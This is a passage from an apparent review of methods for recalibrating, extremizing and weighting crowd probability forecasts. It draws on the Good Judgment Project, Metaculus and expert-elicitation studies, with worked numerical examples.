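On the log-odds scale the curve is a straight line, so recalibrating before or after averaging gives the same result. The two forecasts have log odds of 0 and 2.20, which average 1.10, and doubling this gives 2.20, or 90%. Doubling them first gives 0 and 4.39, which also average 2.20. The same holds for any δ, as long as everyone gets the same curve. Turner and colleagues concluded that recalibrating individuals first is better when averaging log odds, but the shared-curve method that did so well is identical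 to averaging the log odds and then recalibrating once. It is in effect the logit model of Satopää and colleagues with a second parameter. Its advantage over the other shared-curve methods therefore comes from averaging on the log-odds scale, not from recalibrating first.

Recalibrating forecasters before averaging their probabilities has a disadvantage, because the average is underconfident even if every individual is perfectly calibrated, as Ranjan and Gneiting proved. Turner and colleagues fitted the shared curve so that the final average matched the outcomes, which was possible only by distorting the individual forecasts. The fit gave γ = 1.859 and δ = 0.109, which turns a forecast of 50% into 10% and one of 70% into 34%. These numbers partly make up for the effect of averaging, so they don't measure how wrong the typical volunteer was.

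### A separate curve for each person

Fitting a separate curve for each person improved on a shared curve by only 0.002 when Turner and colleagues averaged log odds, even though people err in different ways. One volunteer was overconfident, so that person's curve raised low forecasts and lowered high ones, while the curves of two others did the opposite. The shared curve did better on 131 of the 176 questions, so the personal curves' slightly better average must have come from a small number of questions.

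One reason is a lack of data. Some volunteers answered only one question, which is almost no evidence of their habits. Turner and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates each person's curve partly from that person's record and partly from everyone else's. Someone with a single answer gets roughly the group's curve, and many volunteers' curves therefore differed little from it.

The shared curve was also fitted to make the group's forecast right, while each personal curve was fitted to make one person's forecasts right. With personal curves, nothing corrected the underconfidence that comes from averaging. This probably explains why they gained only 8% when Turner and colleagues averaged probabilities.

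Personal curves have worked better where everyone judges many similar cases with known answers. In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) asked people for the probability that a picture showed a blast cell, a type of white blood cell that matters in diagnosing leukaemia. Such judgements can be used to train image-recognition software. The researchers fitted a curve for each of 360 people recruited online, using the person's judgements of 20 pictures with known answers, and applied it to that person's other judgements. These people were very overconfident. When they were sure a picture showed a blast cell, they were right 68% of the time.

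Recalibration barely changed individuals' accuracy at telling the cells apart, which went from 65.3% to 65.4%. But it raised the group's accuracy from 81.6% to 85.1% when the researchers averaged everyone's probabilities and counted a picture as a blast cell if the average was above 50%. In another experiment, with 78 users of a medical labelling app, many of them medical students, group accuracy rose from 88.3% to 96.7%, while individual accuracy fell from 68.7% to 68.2%.

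The group improved because personal curves change how much each person counts. Someone who guesses at random but claims near-certainty can swing an average. After recalibration, that person's γ is close to zero, so all their forecasts sit near 50% and the people who know something decide the result. A few people were wrong so consistently that their γ was negative, which reversed their answers. Recalibrating each person using six pictures with known answers was enough for most of the gain. The group's accuracy was 82.6% with two pictures, 84.8% with six, and 85.2% with ten.

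Six answers are easy to collect for blood cells but harder for geopolitics, where questions can take months to resolve. Geopolitical questions also differ more from one another, and a person who is overconfident about elections may not be overconfident about oil prices. For most tournaments, a shared curve on log odds is the sensible default, and personal curves are worth trying for people with long records.

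### Correcting an adviser in one's head

An organization may not need a formula to recalibrate forecasts, because the people who read them can learn how far to trust each source. *Subjective recalibration of advisors' probability estimates* (Shlomi and Wallsten, 2010) showed that people notice when an adviser's probabilities are miscalibrated and can adjust for it mentally. For example, a minister who has learned to read an analyst's "90%" as something like 70% is doing informally what a recalibration curve does.

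People don't adjust enough, however. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and said how confident they were. They then saw a computerized adviser's answer and confidence before giving a final answer. Each participant worked with seven advisers in turn, for 54 rounds each. One adviser was as accurate as the participant but claimed 20 percentage points more confidence, and another claimed 20 points less.

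Participants changed how much they relied on each adviser, and their accuracy usually improved, but they were much less accurate than someone making the best use of the same information would have been. They gave too much weight to their own judgement and did not consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to individual answers. In one of the two experiments, the researchers told participants how accurate and how confident each adviser was, and they still made these errors. Judging dots is very different from reading an intelligence report, but the result suggests that telling officials about an analyst's bias is no substitute for correcting the analyst's probabilities.

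### Questions with several answers

A curve that works on yes-or-no questions can give inconsistent probabilities when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose three candidates each have a one-third chance of winning an election. With γ = 2 and δ = 1, the curve changes each chance to 20%, so the three add up to only 60%. It also changes the two-thirds chance that one of the first two wins to 80%, although their separate chances now add up to 40%.

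Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, proved that every recalibration curve except the one that changes nothing can make coherent probabilities incoherent. If n events are equally likely and exactly one of them must happen, each has probability 1/n. The recalibrated probabilities must still add up to 1, so the curve has to leave 1/n unchanged. The chance that one of any k of these events happens is the sum of their probabilities, k/n, so the curve must leave that unchanged too. Since n can be any whole number, the curve can't change any fraction.

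The proof assumes that the original forecasts obey the laws of probability and that the correction depends only on the number the forecaster gave. It doesn't apply when weather forecasters predict rain too often, because an analyst can correct rain and no rain differently, turning 80% for rain into 70% and 20% for no rain into 30%. Turner and colleagues did the same by recalibrating only the probability that the event would happen. With three or more answers, an analyst can recalibrate each probability and then rescale them all to add up to 100%, so the result for one answer also depends on the others.

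Kadane and Fischhoff conclude that it is better to help people give calibrated answers in the first place. They also note that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so the same stated probability can need opposite corrections. This is a good argument against a universal curve, but a weaker one against a curve fitted to one group answering one kind of question. Turner and colleagues' results suggest that such a curve can be useful even though forecasters' numbers are not perfectly consistent.

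Economists often forecast a whole range of possible values instead of one event. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, adapted extremizing to this case. Their data came from the European Central Bank's quarterly survey, in which experts spread 100% over ranges of inflation, economic growth or unemployment. Han and Budescu add up the probabilities from the lowest range upwards, so that F is the chance that the value falls in a given range or below it. With C ranges they replace each F with

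[(C − 1)F]^γ / ([(C − 1)F]^γ + (C − 1)(1 − F)^γ),

which leaves 1/C where it is, and which becomes the ordinary extremizing formula when C is 2. Since the corrected totals still rise from 0 to 100%, the probabilities of the separate ranges add up properly.

In early 2001, one expert gave a 50% chance that inflation would be between 1.5% and 2% that year, but it was 2.35%. An exponent of 0.62 would have given this expert the best score, cutting the Brier score from 0.112 to 0.062. The table also shows the result of applying the same exponent when the probabilities are added up from the highest range downwards.

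| Inflation | Expert's forecast | Exponent 0.62, from the lowest range | Exponent 0.62, from the highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 1.5% | 15% | 13% | 43% |
| 1.5% to 2% | 50% | 27% | 33% |
| 2% to 2.5% | 30% | 34% | 17% |
| 2.5% to 3% | 5% | 26% | 7% |

An exponent below 1 ought to make the forecast less certain without favouring higher or lower inflation. In Han and Budescu's version it also shifts the forecast upwards, because the formula holds the point 1/C fixed, and with nine ranges that point is near the bottom of the scale. The shift would be downwards if they had counted from the top. Fitting an exponent to a single forecast after the outcome is known can therefore make the method look better than it is, since the exponent can move the whole forecast towards the right answer.

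Choosing the best exponent for each forecast in hindsight cut Brier scores by about half on average, which Han and Budescu treat only as proof that the idea can work. For a practical test, they took the exponent that worked best for the group's average forecast in an earlier period and applied it to new forecasts. For the current year, this improved 79% of forecasts and lowered the mean Brier score for inflation from 0.090 to 0.061. It mostly made longer-range forecasts worse.

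### More boldness but no new information

Forecasts that stay close to the base rate can be well calibrated but of little use. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, let the user decide how much certainty about calibration to give up for forecasts that are more spread out. They start with even chances that the forecasts need no correction (γ = δ = 1) and that they do, then use the outcomes to calculate the probability that none is needed. The user sets a minimum for this probability, say 95%, and the method finds the γ and δ that spread the forecasts as widely as possible without going below it.

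They tried this on the news website FiveThirtyEight's forecasts of home wins in all 868 games of the National Hockey League's 2020–21 regular season. The original forecasts ran from 26% to 78% and already had a 99% probability of being calibrated. The best-fitting curve widened the range to between 18% and 84%. When they required at least a 95% probability of calibration, γ was 1.96 and the forecasts ran from 10% to 91%. The Brier score fell only slightly, from 0.236 to 0.233.

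The method needs care with short records, because many different curves pass the test when there are only a few games or elections. In Guthrie and Franck's simulations, it allowed the most extra boldness when there was little data. In a tournament with 100 questions a year, it would allow forecasts to be made much bolder on weak evidence.

As with any relabelling of one person's forecasts, the wider forecasts separate home wins from losses no better than before, because their order stays the same. Guthrie and Franck measured this with the area under the curve, the chance that a game the home team won had a higher forecast than a game it lost. Pure guessing gives 0.5. FiveThirtyEight's figure was 0.65 both before and after recalibration, for every recalibration curve they tried. The same limit applies to a group's average forecast when everyone shares one recalibration curve and the analyst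 averages log odds.

Guthrie and Franck also invented a forecaster who knew nothing about hockey and picked a random number between 26% and 77% for each game. The best-fitting curve had a γ of 0.07 and squeezed these forecasts to between 51% and 56%. That improved the Brier score from 0.267 to 0.249, about what someone would get by always saying 53%, the share of games that home teams won.

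## Giving more weight to forecasters with better records

If everyone shares one recalibration curve, a volunteer who guesses has as much influence as one who follows the news closely. An analyst can change that by taking a weighted average,

combined forecast = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where pᵢ is forecaster i's probability and wᵢ is that person's weight. Relabelling one person's forecasts can't improve resolution, but weighting can, because it changes whose information counts. The hard part is choosing the weights.

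### Past scores and contributions

A simple rule weights each forecaster by the inverse of their average Brier score, w = 1/B. A forecaster who has averaged 0.10 then counts twice as much as one who has averaged 0.20. Squaring the weights raises that ratio to four, and higher powers bring the rule closer to using the best forecaster alone.

But a good score doesn't show that someone adds anything to the group. Forecasters tend to do well on the same questions and badly on the same questions, and an accurate person who only repeats what others know is of little use to the average. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore measure how much worse the group would have done without each person:

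contribution of j = average of (group's Brier score without j − group's Brier score with j),

taken over the questions that j answered. People with positive contributions get weights in proportion to them, and everyone else gets zero.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have answered three easy questions and one hard one. The table shows the probability each gave to the actual outcome, and their weights under both rules, using the 0 to 1 scale.

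| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each easy question | 90% | 80% | 50% | 73% |
| Hard question | 30% | 30% | 80% | 47% |
| Brier score | 0.130 | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.124 |
| Weight from past score | 40% | 34% | 26% | |
| Group's score without this person | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.139 | |
| Contribution | 0.018 | −0.006 | 0.015 | |
| Weight from contribution | 55% | 0% | 45% | |

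Cleo has the worst record, but she was right where the others were wrong, so she adds more to the group than Ben does, whose forecasts are a less confident version of Ana's. On these four questions, the contribution weights would have scored 0.115, while the weights from past scores would have scored 0.124, the same as no weights. But Cleo may just have been lucky on the hard question.

Budescu and Chen tested their weights on forecasts from a public website where 1,233 volunteers gave probabilities for 104 yes-or-no events. They kept the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, and forecast each event using weights calculated from all the other events. Their accuracy scores run from 0 to 100 and convert exactly to Brier scores.

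| Method | Brier score, 0 to 1 scale |
|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 0.117 |
| Plain average of the 220 people with positive contributions | 0.135 |
| Plain average of all 420 | 0.163 |
| Weights from past scores, best 220 people | 0.199 |
| Weights from past scores, all 420 | 0.226 |

Contribution weights cut the error by 28%, and about 60% of that gain came from dropping people who made the group worse. On 90 later events, with the weights recalculated each time an event resolved, the gain was 39%. The gain is less secure than it looks, though. It shrank to 7% when Budescu and Chen used a logarithmic score, and the weights made the forecast 10% worse on the 16 later events about the economy.

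Surprisingly, weighting forecasters by their past scores did worse than weighting them equally. One likely reason is that Budescu and Chen used raw scores, which favour people who pick easy questions. The GJP based its weights on standardized scores instead.

Budescu and Chen also tried contribution weights on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The weights reduced the error by 7% for inflation but only 2% for economic growth, where the result was still no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible ranges. Weighting can't help when none of the forecasters has useful knowledge. The experts' skill was also quite specific, since 41% of them had a positive contribution on one indicator but not the other.

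Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied contribution weights to a geopolitical tournament. *Contribution weighted model* reports that the weights work best when the crowd includes people who have had training or worked in teams, and that they still work when some forecasters are dishonest.

### Cooke's classical model

Experts who meet to advise on a single decision usually have no record of resolved forecasts. Roger Cooke's classical model, which he set out in a 1991 book, tests them first with "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. Risk analysts have used the method for volcanic eruptions and nuclear power plants.

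For each quantity, an expert typically gives a low, a middle and a high value, such that the truth should have a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. Over many questions, then, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in the four brackets that these values create. Call these expected shares pᵢ, and call the shares that the analyst observes over N seed questions sᵢ. The mismatch is

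I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

and the calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by bad luck. The analyst finds it by comparing 2N × I with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An information score K rewards narrow ranges. It is the average over questions of Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the fraction of all plausible values that falls in bracket i. Then

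weight = C × K if C is at least some cutoff, and 0 otherwise.

Two hypothetical experts each answer ten seed questions. The first has one true answer below her low value, one above her high value, and four in each of the two middle brackets, so her C is 0.83. The second is overconfident, with three true answers below his low values, three above his high values, and two in each middle bracket. His C is 0.002, so with a cutoff of 0.05 he gets no weight, however narrow his ranges are.

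Earlier comparisons, as Budescu and Chen summarize them, generally found that Cooke's weights beat both equal weights and the single best expert. But the weights tend to concentrate on a few people, which can produce extreme forecasts. They also lose their value if the seed questions differ too much from the real ones, which is a serious problem in geopolitics because someone who can estimate last year's grain exports may be no good at predicting coups.

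### The GJP's algorithm and prediction markets

Pavel Atanasov and other members of the GJP described the project's algorithm in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). It favours recent forecasts, gives more weight to people with better records, and recalibrates the result. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, give the settings for the final season, when the algorithm worked like this:

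1. Keep only the most recent forecasts on each question. For ordinary teams the algorithm kept the latest 20%, because most volunteers rarely changed their forecasts and old ones missed the news. For superforecasters, who updated more often, it kept 73%.
2. Weight the remaining forecasts by their authors' accuracy, using standardized Brier scores, and by how often they update. By the final season the weights also rose with time spent on the website and with scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. Accuracy mattered most. The most accurate forecaster in the ordinary teams counted about 16 times as much as the median one.
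3. Average the probabilities and extremize the result, with an exponent of 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters.

Suppose ten forecasters of median weight say 60% and the most accurate one says 85%. The plain average is 62%. Giving the best forecaster 16 times the median weight raises the average to 75%, and applying an exponent of 1.5 raises it to 84%, one point below the best forecaster's estimate.

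The GJP compared these methods with prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Its markets used play money, and a price of $30 on a contract worth $100 implied a 30% chance. In the study reported in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to give probabilities directly, alone or in teams, on 261 events. Superforecasters were not part of the comparison, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The market beat the plain average of the probabilities, but the teams' forecasts beat the market once the algorithm had combined them. Their advantage was largest early in long questions, perhaps because traders don't like tying up money in a bet that pays out months later.

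Some of that advantage came from the kind of market. Traders in this one could trade only with each other, which works badly when few people are interested in a question. Atanasov and colleagues also tested a market in which a program always offers to buy or sell. On the third season's 147 questions, it scored 0.211 on the 0 to 2 scale, and the older kind scored 0.245. In the fourth season, ordinary teams with the full algorithm scored 0.203 and the market with the program scored 0.215, a difference that could be due to chance.

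Market prices can benefit from statistical correction too. Extremizing prices from a superforecaster market with the exponent of 1.32 improved the market's score from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the 0.156 the algorithm achieved with teams of superforecasters. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found that combining prices with traders' stated probabilities was more accurate than using prices alone, so the traders must have known things that the prices didn't reflect.

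The full algorithm improved on the plain average by 11% for ordinary teams in the fourth season (from 0.228 to 0.203) and by 6% for superforecasters. These gains include those from recency and extremizing, so the weights alone added less. Both gains are far below the 35% that Tetlock and colleagues credited to better ways of combining forecasts. Team members had already shared much of what they knew, which probably left the algorithm less room to improve on their average.

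### Keeping only the best forecasters

Selecting forecasters is an extreme form of weighting, in which everyone not chosen gets a weight of zero. The table shows the results of selection on the 136 questions of the fourth season, scored on the 0 to 2 scale.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Teams, plain average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Teams, full algorithm | 0.203 | 0.156 |

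A plain average of 139 superforecasters' predictions beat the full algorithm applied to 430 ordinary forecasters, so choosing the people mattered more than the algorithm. The number of people mattered much less. When Atanasov and colleagues averaged only two of the ten superforecaster teams, about 24 to 28 people, the score worsened from 0.166 to 0.176 on average, but every pair of teams they tried still beat the ordinary forecasters with the full algorithm. Nearly all of the superforecasters' advantage was in resolution, and calibration was about equally good in both groups.

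Selecting too few people can make the average less accurate. In Budescu and Chen's inflation data, a plain average of the six best contributors had an error 11% lower than the whole panel's, but averaging fewer than three people was less accurate than averaging everyone.

The table may overstate the effect of selection alone. About 62% of the ordinary forecasters had joined that season, while the superforecasters had at least a season of experience and most of them worked in special teams.

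### Whether superforecasters kept their lead

The top 2% of a group includes some people who were lucky, so their results should normally get worse the next year. Among ordinary forecasters who gave probabilities in two consecutive seasons, the correlation between their ranks was 0.37 from the second season to the third and 0.44 from the third to the fourth. With a correlation of 0.4, someone who finished ahead of 99% of the group would on average finish ahead of only about 70% the next time.

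Superforecasters, by contrast, kept their high accuracy for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions on many topics, as Mellers and colleagues (2015) found in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*. They explain this by describing superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created", because they had ability and motivation but also got better working conditions than anyone else.

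Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' predictions, later compared superforecasters with users of its public site. *Superforecasters* (2021) reports that superforecasters' average error up to 300 days before a question resolved was smaller than the site users' average error 30 days before. This is weak evidence about how much skill lasts, because the company has an interest in the result and the public site is open to anyone.

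### Skill or elite teams

The GJP's cutoff for elite teams allows something close to an experiment, even though people weren't assigned to the teams at random. People who just made the top 2% had almost the same records as people who just missed it, so which side they fell on was largely luck. Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, compared the two groups' accuracy the following season and found that an invitation to an elite team improved a forecaster's standardized score by 0.265 (standard error 0.035). This is a large effect, about half the gap of 0.54 between the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters whom Mellers and colleagues identified early in the tournament.

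The estimate counts everyone invited, including people who declined, so the effect of actually joining was probably larger. It doesn't separate the effect of teamwork from the effects of everything else that came with an invitation, such as the title and, for people who had not had it before, probability training. It applies only to people near the cutoff who answered at least 30 questions in the second season.

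Skill mattered too. In the fourth season, 122 superforecasters traded alone in their own market. Most had qualified by trading in ordinary markets and had never been in an elite team, yet their market's score was 20% better than the ordinary market's. Superforecasters in teams beat ordinary teams by 23%. So most of the superforecasters' advantage in the combined forecast seems to remain without elite teams, though they had some choice of where to work and were more experienced than the people they beat.

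If so, elite teams may help individuals more than they help the average. Sharing knowledge makes each member's forecasts better, but averaging the forecasts of people who work separately already combines some of that knowledge. An organization that needs accurate individuals should therefore care more about elite teams than one that needs only a single combined forecast.

### How long a record needs to be

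Mellers and colleagues ranked forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when each person had attempted about 15 of them. The best 100 and the worst 100 stayed far apart in accuracy on the remaining 174 questions, over two years. About 15 answers are therefore enough to tell the best forecasters in a large group from the worst, but not to rank individuals.

Mellers and colleagues report a reliability of 0.88 for scores based on an average of 121 questions per person, which means that about 88% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between people. A standard formula implies that the reliability after n questions is roughly n/(n + 16.5).

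| Questions answered | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.86 |

An analyst can multiply each standardized score by this number before converting it to a weight, so that someone with an excellent score on ten questions gets only a little more influence than average. These figures are probably optimistic, because the correlations between seasons were only about 0.4. Some of that drop came from removing each season's superforecasters, which left a more similar group, but some of it must be real change in how well people forecast. A minimum of about 50 questions seems reasonable for picking individuals, close to the 45 that Horowitz and colleagues give as the GJP's requirement for an elite team.

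Fifty questions can take most of a year to collect, since half of the GJP's questions stayed open for more than 82 days. The problem was worse in IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which assigned new forecasters to each research group at the start of each six-to-eight-month season. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), a study from one of those groups, researchers had to identify skilled forecasters as early as possible and base their weights on whatever they knew at the time.

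### Forecasters without a record

Before any question resolves, an organization can weight forecasters by their test scores. In the GJP's first two seasons, intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, which explains about a tenth of the variation in it. The correlation between pattern recognition scores and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, so an analyst should rely on tests at first and switch to forecasters' records as questions resolve.

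Forecasters' behaviour is more informative. How often people updated and how long they thought before forecasting had a combined correlation of 0.54 with accuracy, and adding the tests, training and teamwork raised it to 0.64. An analyst can observe both habits within weeks, but they don't reflect talent alone. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the advantage of frequent updaters disappeared. Much of that advantage therefore comes from having more recent forecasts, so an algorithm that already drops old forecasts gains less from giving frequent updaters more weight.

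An analyst who knows nothing about the forecasters may only be able to weight forecasts by how recent they are. *Kairosis*, a paper on combining forecasts that people make at different times, reports that forecasts are usually assumed to improve as time passes, and that one common method discounts older forecasts exponentially. An analyst can also ask people what they think the others will say. Someone who expects to disagree with the group may know something the others don't, and can be given more weight on that question without any past record.

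## Whether corrections fitted to old questions work on new ones

An analyst fits a correction by finding the exponent or curve that would have worked best on past questions, then applies it to open ones. This works only if the new questions, and the people answering them, resemble the old ones, much as weighting forecasters by their records assumes that skill lasts.

Suppose that events a group gave an average probability of 70% used to happen 84% of the time, so an exponent of 2 corrected the group's averages exactly. The table shows the effect of the same exponent after the group or the questions change. The last two columns give the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, which is the avoidable part of the Brier score on the 0 to 1 scale.

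| Situation | Average | True chance | After exponent of 2 | Avoidable error, uncorrected | Avoidable error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old questions | 70% | 84% | 84% | 0.021 | 0 |
| Forecasters copy each other | 70% | 70% | 84% | 0 | 0.021 |
| Better forecasters join | 84% | 84% | 97% | 0 | 0.015 |
| The base rate falls to 10% | 30% | 62% | 16% | 0.104 | 0.219 |

If forecasters can see each other's numbers, many may copy the first person who said 70%. The average then reflects only one person's evidence and needs no correction, so the exponent worsens the forecast by as much as it used to improve it. If they learn from each other instead, or if new members each know everything the old group knew between them, the average reaches 84% without correction and the exponent pushes it too far. The last row assumes that half of the old events happened but only 10% of the new ones do,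 and that the forecasters know this. As with the rain forecasts earlier, stretching the forecast away from the base rate gives the right answer, which is 62% here, while stretching it away from 50% moves it in the wrong direction.

The best exponent varies a lot in practice, even within one tournament. Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, fitted an exponent of about 3.4 to plain averages of the GJP's forecasts, with about 500 people per question. The GJP's algorithm, which first dropped old forecasts and favoured accurate people, used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. An exponent of 3.4 would turn a superforecaster average of 80% into 99%, while 1.32 would turn it into 86%.

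### When the average should become less extreme

Sometimes the average is already too far from the base rate. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) worked out how to combine experts' probabilities when the base rate and how the experts got their evidence are known. Their method usually makes the average more extreme, because every expert's forecast includes the base rate and averaging gives it too much weight. When experts share evidence, the correction is smaller, as in the partial-information model, and can even reverse, moving the average toward the base rate.

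In a version of their example, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Both start at 50%, and each has seen the outcomes of two earlier loans. The first expert saw two defaults and says 75%. The right combined forecast depends on the second expert's estimate and on whether the two experts saw one of the same loans.

| Second expert | Average | Combined, no loan in common | Combined, one loan in common |
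|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 67% | 60% |

In the bottom right cell, the two experts have seen only three loans between them, two of which defaulted. That is less evidence than the average implies, so the forecast should move back towards 50%.

An average can also be too extreme when the experts share no evidence, if their forecasts fall on both sides of the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 10%, one expert says 30% and the other says 5%. The average is 17.5%. The first expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 3.9 and the second's divides them by 2.1, so together they move the odds from 1:9 to about 1:5, a probability of 16.9%. The average is higher because the first forecast is four times as far from the base rate in percentage points as the second, which exaggerates how much stronger the first expert's evidence is. If both experts had said 30%, the correct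 combined forecast would have been 62%, far above the average.

*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2022) reports that its method made the average forecast less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. This happened much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. An analyst can check whether they do before applying any exponent, without knowing how much evidence the forecasters share.

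These figures don't show how often averages of human forecasts need to be moved towards the base rate. The 2017 version combined the predictions of three machine-learning models about a million home loans, 8.5% of which defaulted, and 73,000 used cars, 12.3% of which were defective. It moved the average towards the base rate in about a fifth of cases in both sets. Models that learn from the same data have much of their information in common, perhaps more than people do. The method also gave most weight to the best model, which probably explains some of these cases. It was hardly more accurate than simpler methods. On the loans its logarithmic score, where lower is better, was 0.2327, against 0.2329 for averaging log odds with a fitted exponent and 0.2347 for a plain average. Lichtendahl and colleagues also chose one of its settings using the same scores they reported, so the small lead over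 the fitted exponent means little.

### The argument over Metaculus

The best-documented dispute over a changing crowd of forecasters concerns Metaculus. In 2021, before adopting Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, Sevilla suggested extremizing with an exponent of 2.5 as a general rule. On about 850 Metaculus questions, this barely improved the Brier score of the average log odds, from 0.117 to 0.116, and worsened the logarithmic score from 0.371 to 0.387. An exponent of 1.5 did better than no extremizing on the whole set and on the latest 330 questions.

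A critic who had analysed the same data advised against extremizing Metaculus forecasts. By the site's own measure, its users were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% since, so an exponent fitted to all the years would correct a problem that had mostly gone away. The critic also noted that some exponent will always improve past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated, so finding one is little evidence that it will improve new ones. Metaculus users can also see the site's combined forecast before they give their own, which makes their evidence less independent.

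Sevilla replied that a community's underconfidence should change slowly, and gave about a 70% chance that the exponent that worked best on the latest 100 questions would beat no extremizing on the next 100. The critic ran this test on past data, refitting the exponent as questions resolved. Over about 200 questions, the extremized forecasts did better by a margin too small to notice, and the critic offered to bet against Sevilla at those odds.

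Both were partly right. Refitting to recent questions did no harm, but the gain had become too small to measure. We should expect this from a nearly calibrated crowd, because an exponent fitted to 100 questions is, by a rough calculation, typically off by about 0.2, too much to tell whether the right value is 1.0 or 1.2. Sevilla's later test, on 899 questions, took its factor from theory, which removes the worry about fitting in hindsight. But it pooled the years before and after 2020, so the worry that the users had changed remains.

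Other corrections also lost their advantage on Metaculus. Users had tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen, so in 2021 a formula that slightly lowers every forecast did better than averaging log odds. When Sevilla reran the comparison later, the formula no longer did better. The site's proprietary forecast had the best score in the 2021 comparison, but it had underperformed on the more recent questions.

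### The objection to one curve for every forecast

A single correction curve has a problem even if neither the crowd nor the questions change. Kadane and Fischhoff proved that it can't change coherent probabilities and keep them coherent. The proof assumes a supply of equally likely events, which is easy to grant because a 20% chance can be treated as 200 chances out of 1,000. The more important assumption is that the correction uses only the stated probability.

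Under that assumption, the proof rules out some useful corrections. Suppose an overconfident economist always gives a range that she says has a 50% chance of containing next year's oil price, but the price lands inside it only 30% of the time. Her 50% for "inside" should become 30%, and her 50% for "outside" should become 70%. No single curve can turn 50% into both numbers, but an analyst can correct the two events separately, as with forecasts of rain.

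The proof also shows that combining corrected forecasts can distort the probabilities they imply. Suppose a group gives a leader a 10% chance of falling by June and a 20% chance of falling by December, which implies a 10% chance of a fall between the two dates. With an exponent of 2, these forecasts become 1.2% and 5.9%. The implied chance of a fall between June and December is then 4.7%, nearly four times the chance of a fall by June, though the group thought the two equally likely.

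In practice, tournaments score each question separately, so such contradictions don't lower scores there, while the gains on unseen questions can be large. People's raw forecasts often contradict each other anyway, and Kadane and Fischhoff accept that correcting them may then be useful. Analysts can also avoid much of the problem by using more than the stated number, as Han and Budescu did by correcting a whole distribution at once. It also helps to stretch forecasts away from each event's own base rate instead of from 50%. If three candidates have forecasts of 50%, 30% and 20%, stretching from 50% with an exponent of 2 gives chances that add up to 71%. Stretching from a base rate of one third with the same exponent gives 105%, which needs only slight rescaling.

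Kadane and Fischhoff conclude that a correction is safe only when the new forecasts are made under the same conditions as the old ones. The probabilities people give depend on details such as the response scale and how hard they expect the questions to be. If they expect to get 70% right, their confidence tends to stay near 70% whether they actually get 60% or 80% right, which may be why people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

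### Calibeating

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a correction that doesn't assume that corrections fitted to old questions will work on new ones. It replaces each forecast with the percentage of events that happened when the forecaster gave the same number before. If it has rained on 40% of the days for which she said 70%, her next 70% becomes 40%.

An analyst with hindsight can remove a forecaster's whole calibration error by grouping identical forecasts and replacing the forecast in each group with the frequency at which those events happened. Foster and Hart proved that a correction using only past outcomes achieves the same reduction in the long run, even if an opponent picks the outcomes to defeat it. They call this "calibeating", meaning beating a forecaster by the amount of her calibration error.

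We can see why by following one number, such as 70%. Suppose it comes up for the nth time, and m is the share of earlier events that happened. If the new outcome is x, the rule's penalty is (x − m)². The total penalty of someone who knew the final frequency in advance rises by

(1 − 1/n)(x − m)².

Hindsight would therefore improve the rule's score by at most 1/n on its nth use. Over n forecasts, these losses add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows so slowly that the average loss per forecast shrinks towards zero.

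But the guarantee requires a lot of data. If a forecaster uses ten different numbers ten times each, the ceiling on the loss is 0.29 per question, which is larger than the score of someone who always says 50%. It falls below 0.01 only when she has used each number more than 700 times. Typical losses are smaller, but if a forecaster's 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time, the rule scores better than her own forecasts, on average, only after she has said 90% about 80 times.

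Fitting a curve takes fewer questions because every forecast helps to estimate the same one or two numbers. The GJP asked only 100 to 150 questions a year, so a curve was more practical there.

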